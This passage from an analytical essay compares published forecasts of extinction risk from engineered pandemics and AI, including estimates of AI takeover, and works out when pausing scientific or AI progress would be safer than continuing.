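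Clancy estimated the danger from a 2022 forecasting tournament. About half of the roughly 170 participants were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, and the rest were experts in fields such as biosecurity and AI. Participants debated in groups before giving their final forecasts. Clancy inferred yearly risks from their forecasts for 2030, 2050 and 2100, and the superforecasters' figures differed greatly from the experts'.

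| From the late 2030s | Superforecasters | Biosecurity experts |
|---|---|---|
| Added chance of dying in an engineered pandemic, per year | 0.0021% | 0.0385% |
| Chance of human extinction from an engineered pathogen, per year | 0.00016% | 0.023% |
| Pausing science is better if the long-run future is worth more than | 19,000 to 91,000 years of today's world | 95 to 472 years of today's world |

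The forecasts in the first row would not justify a pause on their own. The superforecasters' figure equals one additional pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 every 48 years, and the experts' figure one every two and a half years. Both are below the added risk of death, about 0.13% a year, above which science would do more harm than good. Extinction risk can reverse this result, because extinction would also destroy whatever comes later. Someone who values the long-run future at 500 years of today's world should want the pause if they accept the experts' forecasts, but not if they accept the superforecasters'. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters.

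The result also depends on how the dangerous period ends. In Clancy's main model, there is a 2% chance each year that something else, such as advanced AI, transforms the world and ends the period, regardless of the pace of science. A year's delay at the start therefore removes a year of danger. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's basic model, the same delay would remove no danger, because society still has to pass through every dangerous level at the usual speed. Clancy also considers that science itself might end the danger, since research funding rose sharply after AIDS, the bioterrorism scares of the early 2000s and COVID-19. In that case, faster science would bring forward the end of the dangerous period as well as its beginning.

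The tournament forecasts rise and then fall. Clancy converts them into the yearly chance of an engineered pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity, assuming that nothing else has transformed the world first. For the biosecurity experts, this chance is 0.18% until 2030, 0.41% from then until 2050 and 0.13% in the second half of the century. For the superforecasters, it is 0.04%, 0.06% and 0.05% over the same periods. Clancy warns that the changes are small compared with the disagreement among individual forecasters, and there were only 14 biosecurity experts. Taken at face value, though, the experts' forecasts peak at a little over twice the present risk, far less than the 500-fold rise in the ten-step example.

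The crossing risk, or total chance of extinction during the period, is also low. It is about 1.1% if the extinction hazard is 0.023% a year and the period has a 2% chance of ending each year. With the superforecasters' figure, it is 0.008%. These forecasters do not expect engineered viruses to create a high peak of risk.

### How high the AI peak might be

The estimates for AI are higher and even further apart. In the same tournament, AI experts and superforecasters each estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They submitted their last forecasts in October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT, so the figures are old for a field that has changed very quickly.

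A 2023 survey asked AI researchers for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", without giving an end date. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reanalysed the 1,321 answers and found that the middle 90% ran from 0% to 70%. Kauk also put the question to 241 AI models, whose median answer was 10%. The models' answers were much closer together than the researchers', but that is little reason to trust them more, because many of the models' explanations cited surveys and experts, and Kauk thinks the models probably repeat what people have written.

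Also in 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which had run the tournament, brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical. Its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports how likely each group thought an existential catastrophe from AI was by 2100. The institute's newest figures come from *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey of experts in May and June of that year. The institute asked them about a less extreme outcome, an AI catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's people die within five years. The experts answered once assuming slow AI progress up to 2030 and once assuming rapid progress.

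The 75% figure behind Gan's scenario comes from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for regulation. It is the chance of an irreversible AI takeover, which might or might not kill everyone, during those 18 months at full speed. The group introduces the figure "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about the speed of development and the difficulty of making AI safe.

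Some individual researchers have also given high estimates, though not quite as high as 75%. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, reports two, from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI.

| Who | Outcome and period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptical group, 2023 | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 0.12% |
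| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, no end date | Median 5%, mean 16% |
| Expert panel, 2026, slow progress | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people by 2100 | 2% |
| Expert panel, 2026, rapid progress | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people by 2100 | 10% |
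| Concerned group, 2023 | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 20% |
| Irving | Extinction, no period given | About 50% |
| Williams | Extinction within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | 70% |
| AI Futures Project, 2026 | Irreversible takeover within 18 months at full speed | 75% |

None of these figures is a hazard rate for today. Most are not quite the crossing risk M either, because M is the risk to a society that actually crosses, while a forecast for 2100 includes the chance that nobody builds dangerous AI by then. The superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate of the risk of extinction from AI when they assumed that AI matching human abilities, or AI with a comparable effect on the world, would arrive by 2070. The lower figures in the table therefore probably understate M, even by the judgment of the people who gave them.

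The figures imply very different risk curves when each is spread over its period. A 75% chance in 18 months is an average hazard of 92% a year, more than 9,000 times Trammell's guess for the present. The superforecasters' 0.38%, spread over the 78 years to 2100, is about 0.005% a year, half of Trammell's guess. Anyone who accepts both the superforecasters' figure and Trammell's should not expect AI to create a risk mountain.

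The 2026 expert panel gave answers for 2030 and 2050 as well as 2100, so one can work out roughly how the hazard changes. With rapid progress, the median forecasts are 1%, 5% and 10%. That is about 0.2% a year until 2050 and 0.1% a year afterwards. With slow progress they are 0.08%, 1% and 2%, or about 0.02% a year until 2030, 0.05% until 2050 and 0.02% after that. The rapid world becomes safer after mid-century, as defenders of growth would hope. But it remains about five times as dangerous as the slow world until at least 2100. (These are catastrophes that most people would survive, and the hazard of extinction could follow another path.)

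In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves society less time to adapt. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result about acceleration assumes that faster progress doesn't have this effect, or at least that adaptation speeds up too. The fivefold difference between the two worlds doesn't isolate the effect of speed, because the worlds also differ in how capable AI becomes. By 2030, AI in the rapid world matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work, while in the slow world it is only a capable assistant.

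If the higher estimates are right, risk may not stay low for much longer. Members of the AI Futures Project give median dates between 2027 and 2030 for the start of the period they consider dangerous. On that view, the forum commenter who wanted to stop while risk was still low would have to stop within a few years.

### Why these are judgments

Of these estimates, only the natural rate is based on a record of past events, and even that is an upper limit. The others are judgments about events that have never happened, such as human extinction caused by advanced AI, and no one would survive such an event to check the forecasts.

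The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the participants on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found that superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall. The two groups' estimates of extinction risk differ by a factor of eight for AI and more than 140 for engineered pathogens, and their short-term record gives no reason to prefer either set of estimates.

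Small differences in how a question is asked can also change the answers enormously. When the tournament's organisers asked members of the public about extinction, the median answer was 5% with one form of the question and 1 in 15 million with another. Answers also vary with who is asked. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), people who came to a Harvard event on the subject put the chance of extinction or disempowerment from AI at 50.5% on average before it began. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave an average of 16.2% on a nearly identical question. People who choose to attend such an event are likely to be more worried than most, and AI had also advanced a lot between the two surveys.

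Combining forecasts doesn't remove the problem. The forum post *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* complains that some of the combined forecasts differ more than tenfold. Its author has more trust in a personal estimate of 50% risk from AI by 2100, despite calling that estimate "poorly-thought-out" and "weakly-endorsed".

Crossing the peak safely would be only weak evidence that the risk had been low. Humanity would be less than four times as likely to survive a crossing risk of 5% (a 95% chance) as one of 75% (a 25% chance). Someone who had thought the two equally plausible beforehand should still give about a 1 in 5 chance that the risk had been 75%.

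### What the estimates imply

The next table applies the conditions for stopping, growing and waiting to a low, a middle and a high estimate of each quantity. The estimates of the present hazard are the bottom of riceissa's range (0.003% a year), Trammell's guess from 2020 (0.01%) and Stern's rate (0.1%). The estimates for the crossing are the superforecasters' 0.38% (rounded to 0.4% in the table), the AI researchers' median of 5% and the AI Futures Project's 75%, which correspond to M values of 0.0038, 0.051 and 1.39.

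The AI figures leave out other dangers, which both societies face during the crossing, so the third column counts years from the end of the crossing and assumes safety from then on. The fourth column assumes a short crossing, a discount rate of 1% a year, natural risk after the crossing, and life no better then than now. The last column gives the wait that minimizes total risk if safety work halves M every ten years.

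| Present hazard | Chance of catastrophe while crossing | Stopping is safer for | Discounted welfare: stop or grow | Best wait before crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003% a year | 0.4% | About 130 years | Stop | 31 years |
| 0.003% a year | 5% | About 1,700 years | Stop | 69 years |
| 0.003% a year | 75% | About 46,000 years | Stop | 116 years |
| 0.01% a year | 0.4% | About 40 years | Grow | 14 years |
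| 0.01% a year | 5% | About 500 years | Stop | 52 years |
| 0.01% a year | 75% | About 14,000 years | Stop | 99 years |
| 0.1% a year | 0.4% | About 4 years | Grow | None |
| 0.1% a year | 5% | About 50 years | Grow | 18 years |
| 0.1% a year | 75% | About 1,400 years | Stop | 66 years |

Depending on which published estimates are used, stopping could therefore be the safer choice for anywhere from four years to 46,000. In the middle row, which is as close to a typical view as these sources allow, it is safer for about five centuries, long enough to matter to everyone now alive and to many generations of their descendants.

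The answer is steadier under other goals. If the goal is to maximize expected lifespan, growth is better than stopping in all nine rows, provided only natural risk remains on the far side. If the far side is half as dangerous as the foot, stopping is better in the three rows with a 75% crossing risk, and growth is better in the rest. Someone who discounts the future but expects life to be twice as good after the crossing should likewise stop only in those three rows. Both results depend on what the far side is like, which hardly anyone has tried to estimate. The closest available estimates are the expert panel's forecasts for after 2050, and they aren't especially reassuring.

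Waiting is safer than crossing at once in every row but one. The exception combines the most dangerous present with the lowest peak, so each year of waiting adds about a quarter as much risk as the whole crossing. In the other rows, some delay is worthwhile even if the estimates are far off. In the middle row, waiting is worthwhile even if safety work takes 350 years to halve the crossing risk. Crossing at once would be the safest plan there only if safety research were much less productive than anyone has proposed.

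However, most of the best waits in the table are far longer than anyone knows how to arrange. The AI Futures Project estimates that if the United States alone halted AI development, China would catch up in about a year, although an international agreement could allow a delay of years or even decades. At the rate of progress in the table, a year of safety work would lower a 75% risk to about 73%, and a 5% risk to 4.7%. In the group's own example, a delay of about a year lowers the risk from 75% to 40%, which would require safety work to go more than ten times as fast as the table assumes.
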